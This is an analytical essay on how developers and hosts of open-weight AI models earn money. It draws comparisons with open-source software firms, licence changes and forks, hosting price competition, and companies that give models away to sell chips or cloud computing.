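A restrictive licence is better for both companies in some other cases, particularly if services are expensive to provide and the originator gains more from the contributor's work than the contributor does. In one of the paper's examples, the contributor's benefit from its own work is 3. When the originator's benefit from that work is 4, the originator limits its effort to 7.7 units to keep the contributor out of the market. When the originator's benefit is 7, it gains enough to accept the competition, so it raises its effort to 12.4 units and the contributor invests as well.

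These results assume that contributors want to sell services. If they are hobbyists, the originator should always choose the most restrictive licence, since it gains from their work and loses no customers to them.

### Whether outsiders improve an open model

Outsiders often build on open models, but they seldom send their work back to the developer. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can submit a few changed lines, which the maintainers can read, test and accept. An insurer that fine-tunes a model gets a different set of weights, or a small file of additional ones. The developer can't tell what improved by reading the weights, and combining versions from a hundred companies would have unpredictable results. Developers do sometimes average several versions of a model, but usually ones they trained themselves. The insurer also has little reason to share a model trained on its customers'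 letters.

Red Hat and IBM launched InstructLab in 2024 to make contributing to a model more like contributing to code. People could submit written examples of a skill or new facts. Software turned these into a larger set of training data, which the project could use to train the model further. Someone still had to check each submission and pay for the training.

For most open models, then, b is close to zero and outsiders add little to the shared product, while hosts and consultants can still compete for the service contracts. August and colleagues' 2018 paper gives an example with a strong contributor in which the originator does best by keeping its software closed if b is low. On this reasoning alone, AI developers have less reason to publish their work than software companies did.

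Developers may also gain in ways the theory leaves out. Riehle points out that open-source companies find it easier to sell to people who already use their product. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, calling open source a "huge advantage for business" because it showed customers that they could run a powerful model on their own hardware and keep control of their data. Outsiders also improve free software for running models, such as vLLM, although closed developers and rival hosts can use those improvements too.

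### What a support contract for a model can cover

A seller can promise to work on a model's bad answer, but it can't promise a clean fix, as Red Hat can for a bug. An engineer can fix a security flaw in vLLM by finding and correcting the faulty lines, but a model that misreads the insurer's policy wording on flood damage has no such lines to correct. The seller can change the prompt, add a filter or retrain the model, but each of these may make other answers worse, as some of the upgrades that Xu and Wu tested did.

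The remaining option is to sell work around the model. The table lists four services the insurer might buy and how much staff time each takes per additional customer.

| Service | What the seller does | Extra staff time per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Tests and patches the programs that run the model | Little, because everyone gets the same patch |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on the insurer's letters | A lot, unless the insurer does it with the seller's tools |
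| Evaluation | Builds a test suite from real claims and repeats it for each new model | A lot at first, then less |
| Legal protection | Pays if someone sues over the model's output | Little until there is a claim |

Red Hat has concentrated on the serving software. In 2024 it released Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, which combines its operating system with tools for running and adapting models, and in 2025 it released a supported product built on vLLM. It also tests open models from other developers and publishes compressed versions that need less memory. As in its Linux business, Red Hat maintains code written largely by others and can sell the same work many times. IBM reports Red Hat's results within its software business and doesn't give a separate revenue figure for these AI products.

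### Selling legal protection

IBM publishes its Granite models under the permissive Apache licence, so anyone may use them for free. Businesses that use Granite through watsonx.ai, IBM's paid AI service, also get an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their costs, without limit, if someone makes a legal claim that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Businesses that download the same weights from Hugging Face don't get this indemnity. Red Hat has also offered support and indemnity for the Granite models in its own AI product.

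If IBM charged 1,000 customers an extra $20,000 a year for this protection, it would collect $20 million and might pay out nothing for years. But the customers' risks are linked because they all use the same model. If one publisher won a case over Granite's output, others could bring similar claims against hundreds of customers at once. A promise like this is believable from a company as large as IBM but not from a small support company.

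The seller also needs to know what data the model was trained on. IBM chose Granite's training data, so it can judge the risk better than a company that supports a model someone else trained. A business that prefers one of the leading Chinese open models may find it harder to get the same protection.

Linux companies could remedy copyright infringement more easily than AI developers can. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, claiming that Linux contained SCO's code. The following year, Red Hat promised its customers that it would replace any infringing code. An AI developer can't easily remove a book used in training, because the book's influence is spread across the model's weights. The developer may have to filter the model's output or train a new model.

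OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also indemnify business customers for their closed models, so IBM's promise to indemnify Granite customers mostly removes a disadvantage of choosing an open model. It mainly helps IBM win customers who would otherwise reject an open model. IBM doesn't publish how much revenue the promise brings in.

### Mistral and Cohere as service companies

Mensch told the conference covered by Computer Weekly that most of Mistral's business came from projects in which its staff help large organisations choose tasks for AI and connect the models to their systems. Mistral also sells hosted models, tools for training custom models and building agents, and a coding and office agent called Vibe that customers can run on their own machines, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*.

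This business has grown quickly. In February 2026 Mensch said that Mistral's revenue run rate, meaning the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier (PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*). In April Mistral forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year, a run rate of $960 million. Its revenue for the whole of 2026 would be lower, about $680 million if monthly sales rose steadily from $33 million in January to $80 million in December.

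Mistral had more than 100 large customers by August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* If all of the $400 million came from these customers, they would pay an average of up to $4 million each a year. The larger firm in the earlier example would pay about $620,000 a year for 2 billion tokens a day at the median prices for large open models. Mistral's customers are therefore probably buying much more than tokens.

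Mistral's customers pay partly for staff time. Nolan reports that most have multi-year contracts that combine models with long projects, and that a third of Mistral's 168 open jobs were in selling to and working with businesses. One job advert, Redpoint's *AI Deployment Strategist, AI4Engineering*, describes a job with 30% to 60% travel, partly to help install the software at customers' sites. The work includes running workshops and dealing with each customer's security team. It is hard to sell the same project to a second customer, though Mistral may be able to reuse some of the software it wrote for the first.

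Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, argues that long contracts make each customer more profitable than short trials do. That could be true even if the contracts take a lot of staff time, because the company spends less on finding new customers. But Mistral hasn't published how its revenue divides between software, computing and services, so outsiders can't check how profitable these contracts are.

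Cohere promises customers similar control. It offers to install its models on a customer's own premises or in an isolated part of a cloud, and also sells a service that runs models on machines reserved for one customer. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million. Recurring revenue normally comes from subscriptions and excludes one-off projects, which suggests that Cohere has substantial income that isn't billed by the hour. But a subscription can include a lot of help from staff, and Cohere hasn't published a breakdown either.

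In September 2026 Cohere signed a final agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that had stopped developing leading models and turned to software that connects AI to business systems. The deal reportedly values the combined company at $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). That is about 80 times Cohere's recurring revenue, compared with the roughly ten times revenue IBM paid for Red Hat. Investors must expect Cohere to grow a great deal, which would be difficult if every new contract needed more engineers.

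LightOn, a smaller, publicly listed French AI company, reported revenue of €1.7 million for 2025, up 54% from 2024. Sales of licences for its Paradigm software nearly tripled, while sales of custom services fell. LightOn had planned this change because it wanted to become a subscription software company. Its revenue is too small to show that a developer of large models could do the same.

Mistral still relies on investors despite its service income. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), nearly nine times its February run rate. It plans to spend much of the money on computing power for training. It is also building data centres and renting out their capacity, which could increase revenue without a matching rise in staff. However, it faces strong competitors in hosting.

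## Earning money from hosting, and competition from rival hosts

The maker of a free program can run it for customers and charge them for using it. Software companies call this a managed service. Suppose the insurer keeps its claims in a free database. It can install the database on its own server and have staff make backups and apply updates, or pay the maker to do all of that over the internet. Once the maker has automated the work, an extra customer takes up little staff time, which is an advantage over consulting. But if the licence allows it, other companies can sell the same program as a service without having paid to write it.

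### How MongoDB earns money from a free database

MongoDB, an American company, gives away a database of the same name. In 2016 it launched Atlas, a hosted version that runs on machines MongoDB rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers pay for the storage and computing they use. Atlas brought in 41% of the company's revenue in the quarter to January 2020 and, according to MongoDB (2025), 75% in the quarter to October 2025.

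In the quarter to July 2026, MongoDB (2026) earned $566 million from Atlas, 29% more than a year earlier. More than 69,300 customers used the service, paying an average of about $8,200 each that quarter. The company also sells a paid edition that customers run themselves, and sales of that and related products grew even faster over the same period. EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026) reports that Atlas again grew by 29% in the following quarter, while total revenue grew by 24%. Those growth rates imply that Atlas's share of total revenue had reached about 78%.

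Subscriptions, which include Atlas, cost MongoDB 23 cents per dollar of revenue to provide in the July quarter. Its consulting and training business, which depends most on staff time, lost money, with revenue of $24.6 million and costs of $27.8 million. The whole company made a net profit of $41 million, but its net loss since its founding was still nearly $1.9 billion.

Atlas has an advantage that companies hosting AI models lack, because it stores its customers' data. To leave, the insurer would have to move all its claims and perhaps rewrite the software that searches them. When the insurer asks a hosted model for a draft letter, the host doesn't need to keep anything, so the insurer can send its next request to a different host.

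### When cloud companies sell the same program

By 2018 some cloud companies, particularly in Asia, were selling MongoDB's database as a service. That October MongoDB replaced its open-source licence with one it had written, the Server Side Public License. Under this licence, anyone who sells the database as a service has to publish the code of all the software that runs the service, including backup and monitoring tools. Few cloud companies would do that, so in practice most have to make a deal with MongoDB or stop selling the service.

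MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence but eventually gave up. RedMonk blames both a flawed review process and the nature of the licence. People call software with such terms "source available", because anyone can read the code but the licence restricts how some of them can use it.

The new licence had mixed results. Alibaba made a deal with MongoDB in 2019 that let it go on selling the database. Amazon instead released DocumentDB, a service that accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB but runs on Amazon's own code. A licence restricts the use of a program's code, but it can't stop a rival with enough engineers from writing a substitute.

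Other companies followed MongoDB. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that companies have moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. Companies usually do this because their investors want more profit and large cloud companies are competing for the same customers. A company can't withdraw the versions it has already published, so outsiders can copy the last open version and develop it separately as a "fork". Foster studied three cases in detail.

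| Program | What it does | New licence | Fork | Who started the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Searches large collections of text | February 2021 | OpenSearch, 68 days later | Amazon |
| Terraform | Sets up cloud systems | August 2023 | OpenTofu, 15 days later | A group of companies that used Terraform |
| Redis | Stores data that programs need quickly | March 2024 | Valkey, 8 days later | Redis contributors from several companies |

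Elastic, which owns Elasticsearch, accused Amazon of profiting from the program without collaborating on it. Redis similarly complained that it had paid for most of the development of its program while large cloud companies made most of the sales, according to ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*. In 2018 Redis had promised to keep the program under its old licence.

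HashiCorp, which owns Terraform, had smaller rivals. Its new licence bars others from using Terraform in competing products, but each version becomes open source after four years. Spacelift, which sells a service for managing Terraform and similar tools, contributed more than half of the code added to OpenTofu in the project's first year.

### What the new licences achieved

A company that changes its software's licence can lose the free work of outsiders, but only if outsiders were contributing. Elastic's staff wrote about 95% of the new lines of code in Elasticsearch both before and after the change, and HashiCorp's staff wrote at least 90% of Terraform's. Redis relied much more on other companies. In the year before its licence changed, twelve regular contributors from outside made 54% of the changes to the program, though many of these were small. In the six months after the change, none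 of them made more than a few. By then, eighteen people who had worked on Redis were working on Valkey.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that contributors had invested too much time in Redis, and in products built on it, to abandon that work. AWS has an interest in this account because it sells services based on Valkey, but Foster's figures support the account.

Customers moved more slowly than programmers. Computing's *Database dust-up* describes a survey of 151 IT managers in which 75% of Redis users were testing, considering or already using Valkey. Only 7% of those surveyed were using it, compared with 67% who used Redis as their main program of this kind. Percona, a contributor to Valkey, paid for the survey, so the 75% may be too high. The 7% is easier to believe, and it is consistent with switching costs slowing adoption.

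The effect on revenue is less clear. RedMonk's *software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, a data company that had also restricted its licence. Revenue kept rising after the licence changes, at about the same rate as before in the companies with figures for both periods. MongoDB's market value rose greatly, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell.

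RedMonk is rightly cautious about this result, because only four companies had both changed their licences and published accounts, and nobody knows how they would have fared without the change. If Amazon had been about to take half of Elastic's customers, steady growth would mean that the new licence had worked very well. Three of the four companies were also RedMonk's clients. Even so, judging by these results, a restrictive licence is unlikely to bring a quick, large rise in sales.

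Two of the companies later went back to offering an open-source licence, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Both added the Affero GPL, which requires a company that changes the program and offers it over a network to share its changes. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, argued that the restriction had worked, since Amazon was now committed to OpenSearch and customers no longer confused the two products. That may be right, but Elastic had also gained a permanent, well-funded competitor. In September 2024 Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, which makes the fork a safer choice for other companies.

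The developer of an open AI model can restrict its next release in the same way, and rivals can keep hosting the old weights. But rivals can't easily continue the model's development as the Valkey group did, because a competitive successor needs another expensive training run. They would more likely switch to an open model from a different developer.

### Many hosts for the same weights

A service that hosts a free model is easier to copy than one that hosts a database. Every host can download the same weights, and many run them with the same free software, vLLM. A host can stand out only by offering something better, such as faster answers, greater reliability or a lower price.

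Nagle and Yue found that 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter in September 2025, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered OpenAI's closed GPT-5. More sellers don't produce competition if the developer sets the price. Anthropic, Amazon and Google offered Claude Sonnet 4 through five services between them, and all five charged the same price.

Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23. (The logarithm makes a fall from $2 to $1 count the same as a fall from 20 cents to 10.) The number of hosts therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log prices (the square of −0.23). Other factors matter more, probably including the size of the model.

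The correlation also doesn't prove that extra hosts lower the price. Small models are cheap to run, which may attract more hosts. Nagle and Yue used the lowest price available for each model, and the lowest of 16 prices will tend to be below the lowest of two even if hosts choose prices at random. But they report that their results hold with median prices, and that hosts of the same model charge similar amounts. This similarity is perhaps better evidence of competition than the correlation, because it suggests that a host can't charge much more than its rivals.

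OpenRouter adds to the pressure on hosts because, by default, it favours cheaper hosts when distributing requests for a model. A host that raises its price can therefore lose traffic without any customer deciding to leave.

Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens that summer, weighted by use, and closed models cost $1.86. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the difference to competition among hosts, but they didn't observe what either kind of model cost to run, so some of the gap may come from closed models being larger. Taboga makes a similar but more cautious claim about DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, that once the weights were public, the cost of renting processors limited what anyone could charge for running it.

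### What DeepSeek's service cost to run

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its hosting business in March 2025. Over 24 hours at the end of February, its service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 processors, which would cost $87,072 for the day at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each.

If DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027 and made a profit of 545% on cost, the figure that most news reports used. The machines would have cost about 15% of revenue, leaving a margin of 85%, higher than MongoDB's.

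DeepSeek explained that its real income was much lower than the theoretical revenue because many people used its website and app for free, the V3 model cost less than R1, and customers got a discount at night. The company needed to collect only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost of its machines, so it may well have made money on them. The calculation leaves out the costs of staff, research and training.

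The figures also show how far competition could push the price down. DeepSeek's machines cost 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together, while its list prices averaged 72 cents. A host that could run R1 as cheaply could charge 20 cents and still make a profit. DeepSeek made this easier by releasing, in the same week, several of the programs it used to run its models efficiently.

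### How many tokens pay for a training run

A developer has to recover the cost of training from whatever is left after it has paid for inference. The sum is simple:

tokens the developer must serve = training cost ÷ margin per token

size of the market needed = tokens the developer must serve ÷ developer's share of hosting

Suppose training a model costs $50 million and the developer keeps $0.20 per million tokens after running costs. The developer has to serve 250 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If rival hosts serve nine tenths of the demand, customers have to use 2,500 trillion tokens in total before the developer breaks even.

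A margin of $0.20 is optimistic because the average price of an open model is $0.23. The table shows the results at lower margins. The last column assumes the model sells for four months before a better one replaces it.

| Margin per million tokens | Tokens the developer must serve | Total use needed at a 10% share | Developer's daily volume for 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 250 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
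| $0.05 | 1,000 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 8.3 trillion |
| $0.02 | 2,500 trillion | 25,000 trillion | 20.8 trillion |

Hosts can now reach volumes like those in the first row. Fireworks AI processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, so it would process 250 trillion in about six days. But those tokens are spread across many models from many developers, most of whom receive nothing from Fireworks unless their licences require payment.

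Training costs also vary widely. Taboga cites an estimate of $5.6 million for the computing that trained DeepSeek-V3, excluding earlier research and experiments. At a margin of $0.20 per million tokens, DeepSeek could recover that by selling 28 trillion tokens. The Stanford AI Index put the computing for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at about $170 million, which would take 850 trillion tokens to recover at the same margin. A developer with low training costs can recover them with a much smaller share of the hosting, which helps explain why DeepSeek could publish its weights on generous terms.

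### Licences that limit rival hosts

A developer can use its licence to charge other hosts or keep them out. The limits in well-known licences vary widely.

| Model | Who faces a limit | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Nobody | Only keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it | Ask Meta for a separate licence |
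| Kimi K2 (2025) | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Show the name "Kimi K2" to users |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Companies that sell hosting of the model | Reach an agreement with Mistral |

Meta's limit on Llama was aimed at companies of its own size, so a specialised host such as Together AI, with far fewer than 700 million users, could sell Llama freely. Moonshot's condition for K2 brought it publicity but no direct income. Only Mistral's terms address rival hosts, and they resemble MongoDB's 2018 licence change.

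Even a small fee from other hosts could greatly reduce the total use a developer needs to recover its costs. If other hosts paid the developer $0.05 per million tokens, and it still earned $0.20 per million on the tenth of tokens it served itself, it would receive an average of $0.065 per million tokens across all hosts. It would then recover its costs at about 770 trillion tokens of total use instead of 2,500 trillion.

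If a developer charges a fee for hosting its model, hosts and customers can choose another one. For the smaller firm in the earlier examples, the median price of a large open model in December 2026 works out at about 84 cents per million tokens, so a fee of 5 cents would add 6% to its bill. The firm might accept that for a better model, but Large 4 trailed the best Chinese models in Amazon's tests. The fee also brings in nothing from businesses that run the model themselves, and the developer may struggle to detect a host that has fine-tuned and renamed the model.

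### Selling the model before releasing the weights

A developer can also sell access for a while before it publishes the weights. Moonshot did this for 11 days with Kimi K3 and for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a model sells for 120 days with steady demand, and the developer serves every customer for the first 12 days and a tenth of them after that, it gets 19% of total sales, compared with 10% if it had published the weights at the start. Waiting 60 days would raise its share to 55%.

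During a long delay, customers who want to run the model themselves may choose another one, and a model that is two months old when its weights appear may already be behind a rival's. Demand also isn't steady. If many customers try a new model in its first week, a short delay is worth more than this example suggests, provided the developer can serve them all.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on the evening of 19 July. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and come close to the limit of its machines. Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers and planned to reopen places gradually as it added capacity. It would also sell its coding product and general assistant separately to new subscribers, so that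 it could match its machines more closely to demand.

Moonshot paused new subscriptions eight days before it published K3's weights, so it was turning new subscribers away for most of the time it was the model's only host. The announcement covered consumer subscriptions, not token sales to businesses, but both need the same scarce processors. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connects the shortage to China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips.

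A developer with too few machines to serve every customer may lose little by publishing its weights, because other hosts serve the customers it would have had to refuse. Those hosts also keep businesses interested in the model until the developer has more machines. The developer then has to win those customers from hosts that already work well for them.

Moonshot's recurring revenue was $300 million a year in June 2026, before K3 came out. Taboga cites reports that the company was seeking a stock-market listing that would value it at about $30 billion, or about 100 times its yearly revenue, even though it gives away its main product. Investors willing to pay that much must have expected it to get much more computing power or to earn money in other ways.

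### Faster answers and customised models

Competing hosts do not all have to match the lowest price. In the earlier example, a busy host with a $20-an-hour server had costs of $1.33 per million tokens. If its engineers double the server's output, the cost falls to 67 cents. The host can then keep charging $1.33 and earn 66 cents per million tokens until its rivals catch up, or charge less and take their customers.

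Some customers will also pay for speed. Moonshot's service ran K3 slowly, so a programmer waiting for a coding agent might pay extra for a host that was twice as fast. Groq and Cerebras, two hosts that design their own chips, compete largely on speed.

Serving a model quickly gives its developer less of an advantage than it gives a specialist host. The developer knows the model first and can design it to run well on its own machines, as DeepSeek did, but other hosts can study the weights as soon as they are public. All hosts can then use improvements to shared programs such as vLLM.

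Hosts have a better chance of keeping customers if they run customised models. Suppose the insurer uses Fireworks to fine-tune an open model on its past letters. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Fireworks can keep one copy of the original model on a server and load each customer's extra weights when that customer sends a request. The insurer shares the cost of the server with other customers, which would be difficult if it ran the model itself.

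The insurer also can't look up what 16 other hosts charge for its version, because no one else offers it. It can usually move the extra weights to another host, but it has to find one that supports them, upload them and test the results again. These modest switching costs let the host charge a little more than it could for a standard model.

Hosting fine-tuned models may be a large business. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that, according to Fireworks, more than 95% of the company's traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their study because customers don't buy them in the same standard market. The prices in their study therefore cover the most competitive part of hosting and, if Fireworks is at all typical, exclude much of the industry's traffic.

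Model developers can offer fine-tuning too, and Mistral already sells tools for training custom models. But a developer normally wants customers to use its own models, while an independent host can fine-tune whichever open model suits the job. A customer that expects the best open model to change every few months has a reason to prefer the independent host.

### What the hosts earn

Hosts report rapid growth in volume. Fireworks processed about 10 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 and roughly four times that by August 2026. Together AI handles more than 400 trillion a month, or about 13 trillion a day. Constellation Research repeats the company's statement that it handled only about 30 billion a month nine months earlier, which would mean it grew more than 13,000-fold. The starting figure looks far too low. At the average open-model price of summer 2025, 30 billion tokens would have brought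 in about $7,000 a month, yet Together was already established and had raised $305 million in a single funding round. The comparison probably covers only part of its business.

Revenue is harder to establish, because these companies don't publish full accounts. Fireworks reportedly had annualised revenue of more than $280 million in October 2025, when investors valued it at $4 billion. That is just under 8 cents per million tokens at its volume at the time. The true figure may be lower, because some of the revenue comes from customers who rent whole machines instead of paying for tokens. Press reports in 2025 put Fireworks' gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as processors, at around 50%. MongoDB's was 74% in the quarter to July 2026.

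At those rates Fireworks kept a little under 4 cents per million tokens, from which it still had to pay engineers and sales staff. To recover $50 million at the same margin, the developer in the earlier example would need to serve about 1,300 trillion tokens, five times as many as at $0.20.

Baseten, another host, mostly runs customers' own or customised models on machines reserved for each customer, and charges for machine time. Investors valued it at $2.15 billion in September 2025 and $5 billion in January 2026. They evidently expect hosting to be profitable, though a rising valuation is weak evidence of current margins.

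Hosts can do well on thin margins because they don't pay to train the models. If customers lose interest in one model, a host such as Fireworks can load another onto the same processors the next day. A developer whose model loses customers has already spent the training money, and must find another $50 million to train a new one before it has anything new to host.

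## Giving a model away to sell something else

A company that sells chips or cloud computing may not need to earn anything from a model it gives away. An insurer that drafts its letters with a free model still has to pay someone for the computing. Economists call two products complements if making one cheaper raises demand for the other, as cheaper printers do for ink. A company that sells ink can afford to lose money on printers, and one that sells computing may be able to do the same with models.

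### When a free model pays for itself

A company gains by releasing a model if

extra profit on the complement > cost of the model + profit on model sales given up

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million to train a model that it plans to give away, and the free model takes $40 million of profit from the other models it sells. If the company keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar that customers spend on its cloud, the release has to bring in about $467 million of extra cloud sales to break even. A chip company that spends the same on training, sells no models and keeps 70 cents per dollar would need only $143 million. If a company would have trained the model anyway, perhaps for its own products, it can ignore the training cost and compare only the extra profit from cloud or chip sales with the profit lost on other models.

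Competitors may get much of the extra spending. If the cloud company has a fifth of the market and gets the same share of the new spending, the free model has to raise total cloud spending by $2.3 billion to bring the company its $467 million. A licence that restricts rival hosts can increase the company's share, though it may also put off some users.

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) analyses a case where the complement is the model owner's own applications. The owner can sell access to its model now, or publish it so that outsiders speed up improvements that later benefit those applications. Habibi predicts that companies with a middling share of all the applications that could use the model are the most likely to publish.

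A simpler calculation than Habibi's shows why. Let s be the owner's share of applications. Outsiders hold the rest, and their improvements are worth 100 × (1 − s) to all applications together, of which the owner gets the share s. If the model stayed closed, the outsiders would pay the owner 20 × (1 − s) for access. The owner's net gain from publishing is then

(1 − s) × (100 × s − 20)

Outsiders would pay more for access if the model were far better than its rivals, so the last column of the table uses 70 instead of 20.

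| Owner's share of applications | Net gain, small lead over rivals | Net gain, large lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | −54 |
| 30% | 7 | −28 |
| 60% | 16 | −4 |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |

A small owner gets little of the benefit from outsiders' work, and an owner of nearly everything has few outsiders left to help it. Almost any owner with a large lead does better by selling access to its model. Habibi's data partly support this. Companies were less likely to publish a model the further ahead of its rivals it was, and large technology companies were more likely to publish than others.

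In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure how much of the benefit of openness comes later. They scored how open each model was using data from Hugging Face and developers' documentation. In their analysis, the owner decides how open to be, other companies decide which model to build on, and those companies' work helps the owner improve its next model. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half the cost of openness, and they argue that the long-term value of better, more widely used models covers the rest.

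That long-term value is inferred by assuming that owners choose the most profitable level of openness, then working out what the future must be worth to justify that choice. A chip company that publishes models to sell chips could produce a similar gap, as could a start-up that has misjudged its market. Outsiders seldom send improved weights back to the developer, although the developer can learn from what they build.

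### Who owns the complements

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2025), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that control of complementary assets will decide who profits from AI. They expect that neither patents nor secrecy will keep competitors out for long, but a competitor that knows how to build a model still needs the means to train and sell it.

Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets: computing power for training, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, performance tests, private training data and user feedback. Large technology companies already have much of this. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2024, which Azoulay and colleagues value at about $10 billion. Meta let anyone download its Llama models but kept the processors, and so kept control over how to train the next version.

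A leak in March 2023 supports their argument. Someone released the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved applicants. Azoulay and colleagues found that by the end of the year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still found many customers for their closed models.

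### Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba

Of the companies that give models away to sell something else, Nvidia can most easily recover the cost. It publishes the Nemotron models, in some cases with their training data, and earns its money from chips. The newsletter A Letter a Day reports that Nvidia is investing $26 billion in research on open models. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $37 billion of extra sales to recover the investment. Taboga puts Nvidia's revenue at $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026.

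Nvidia may support open models because its largest customers are trying to need it less. Microsoft has announced its own Maia 300 chip, which Patience expects to reduce Microsoft's dependence on both Nvidia and OpenAI. Open models help smaller hosts and businesses that can't design chips to compete with those large customers, and many of these smaller companies buy from Nvidia. A Letter a Day argues instead that the profit closed developers take is money not spent on processors. This seems too simple, since closed developers spend heavily on processors themselves.

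Nvidia doesn't need to make the best open model, because it also gains when other companies' models run on its chips. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra completed 4% of the private software tasks in Amazon's tests, compared with 65% for Ergo. But Nvidia can sell processors to run models from Moonshot or Meta without paying to train them. Other companies that sell products used with AI models can also benefit from rivals' models, so each has a reason to let someone else pay for training.

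Amazon's licence for Ergo makes it harder for large companies to profit from hosting the model. Anyone can run, modify and redistribute Ergo without a fee. But according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer it as a hosted service if the company and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Fireworks, for example, is well above that limit. Amazon can therefore refuse or charge large rivals while still letting small hosts offer Ergo freely.

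*AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon also built Ergo alongside Trainium3SR, its own chip for running models. Millward puts the standard service at more than 400 tokens a second and a "Turbo" mode on the new chip at 2,200. The insurer's 500-token draft would take just over a second on the standard service and about a quarter of a second in Turbo mode. Turbo mode is still in limited preview and has no public price. A rival host can download Ergo's weights but would have to match Turbo mode's speed on other hardware.

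Amazon gave up few model sales by releasing Ergo, because it hadn't released a model in its own Nova series for a year. Ergo may take some work, mostly the easier tasks, from Claude, which Amazon also sells through Bedrock. Ergo completed 20.5% of the longest tasks in Amazon's private tests, while Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6%. Amazon has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can profit when customers choose a closed model.

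Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on Alibaba Cloud. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. Most of these probably bring Alibaba no income, since their makers can run them anywhere, but they give many programmers experience with Qwen. Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of 39.8 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion) in the quarter to September 2025, 34% more than a year earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much of that growth came from giving models away. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of that period, closed.

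### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has no large cloud or chip business to benefit from free models, but it can release a model weaker than its best and lose very little. In August 2025 it published two gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache licence. Taboga notes that OpenAI designed them to run on modest hardware, including processors made for home computers. The larger one roughly matched o4-mini, a small closed model OpenAI already sold, and two days later OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5. A customer that could pay for GPT-5 had little reason to choose gpt-oss unless it had to run the model itself. OpenAI couldn't have sold GPT-5 to such a customer anyway. Google has taken a similar approach with its small Gemma models.

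The benefit to OpenAI is harder to measure. Programmers who learn on gpt-oss might later pay for OpenAI's closed models, and gpt-oss gives them an alternative to Chinese open models. Taboga treats the release as one of several American responses to DeepSeek.

Meta was once the clearest example of a large company giving away its best work. Azoulay and colleagues thought that the best hope for open AI might be a single "rogue" technology giant that used openness against the others, and they had Meta in mind. They suggested that such a company could use outsiders' improvements in its own products, sell services on top of a standard model, improve its reputation and attract researchers. They also warned that Meta might change its terms if openness conflicted with its wider goals, as Google had sometimes done with Android phone software.

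In April 2026 Meta changed course, offering Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid API without publishing the weights. In October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it plans to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open. This fits Habibi's finding about performance, because Meta withheld the weights of the model that could compete with the best and gave away one that trailed several other open models in Amazon's tests.

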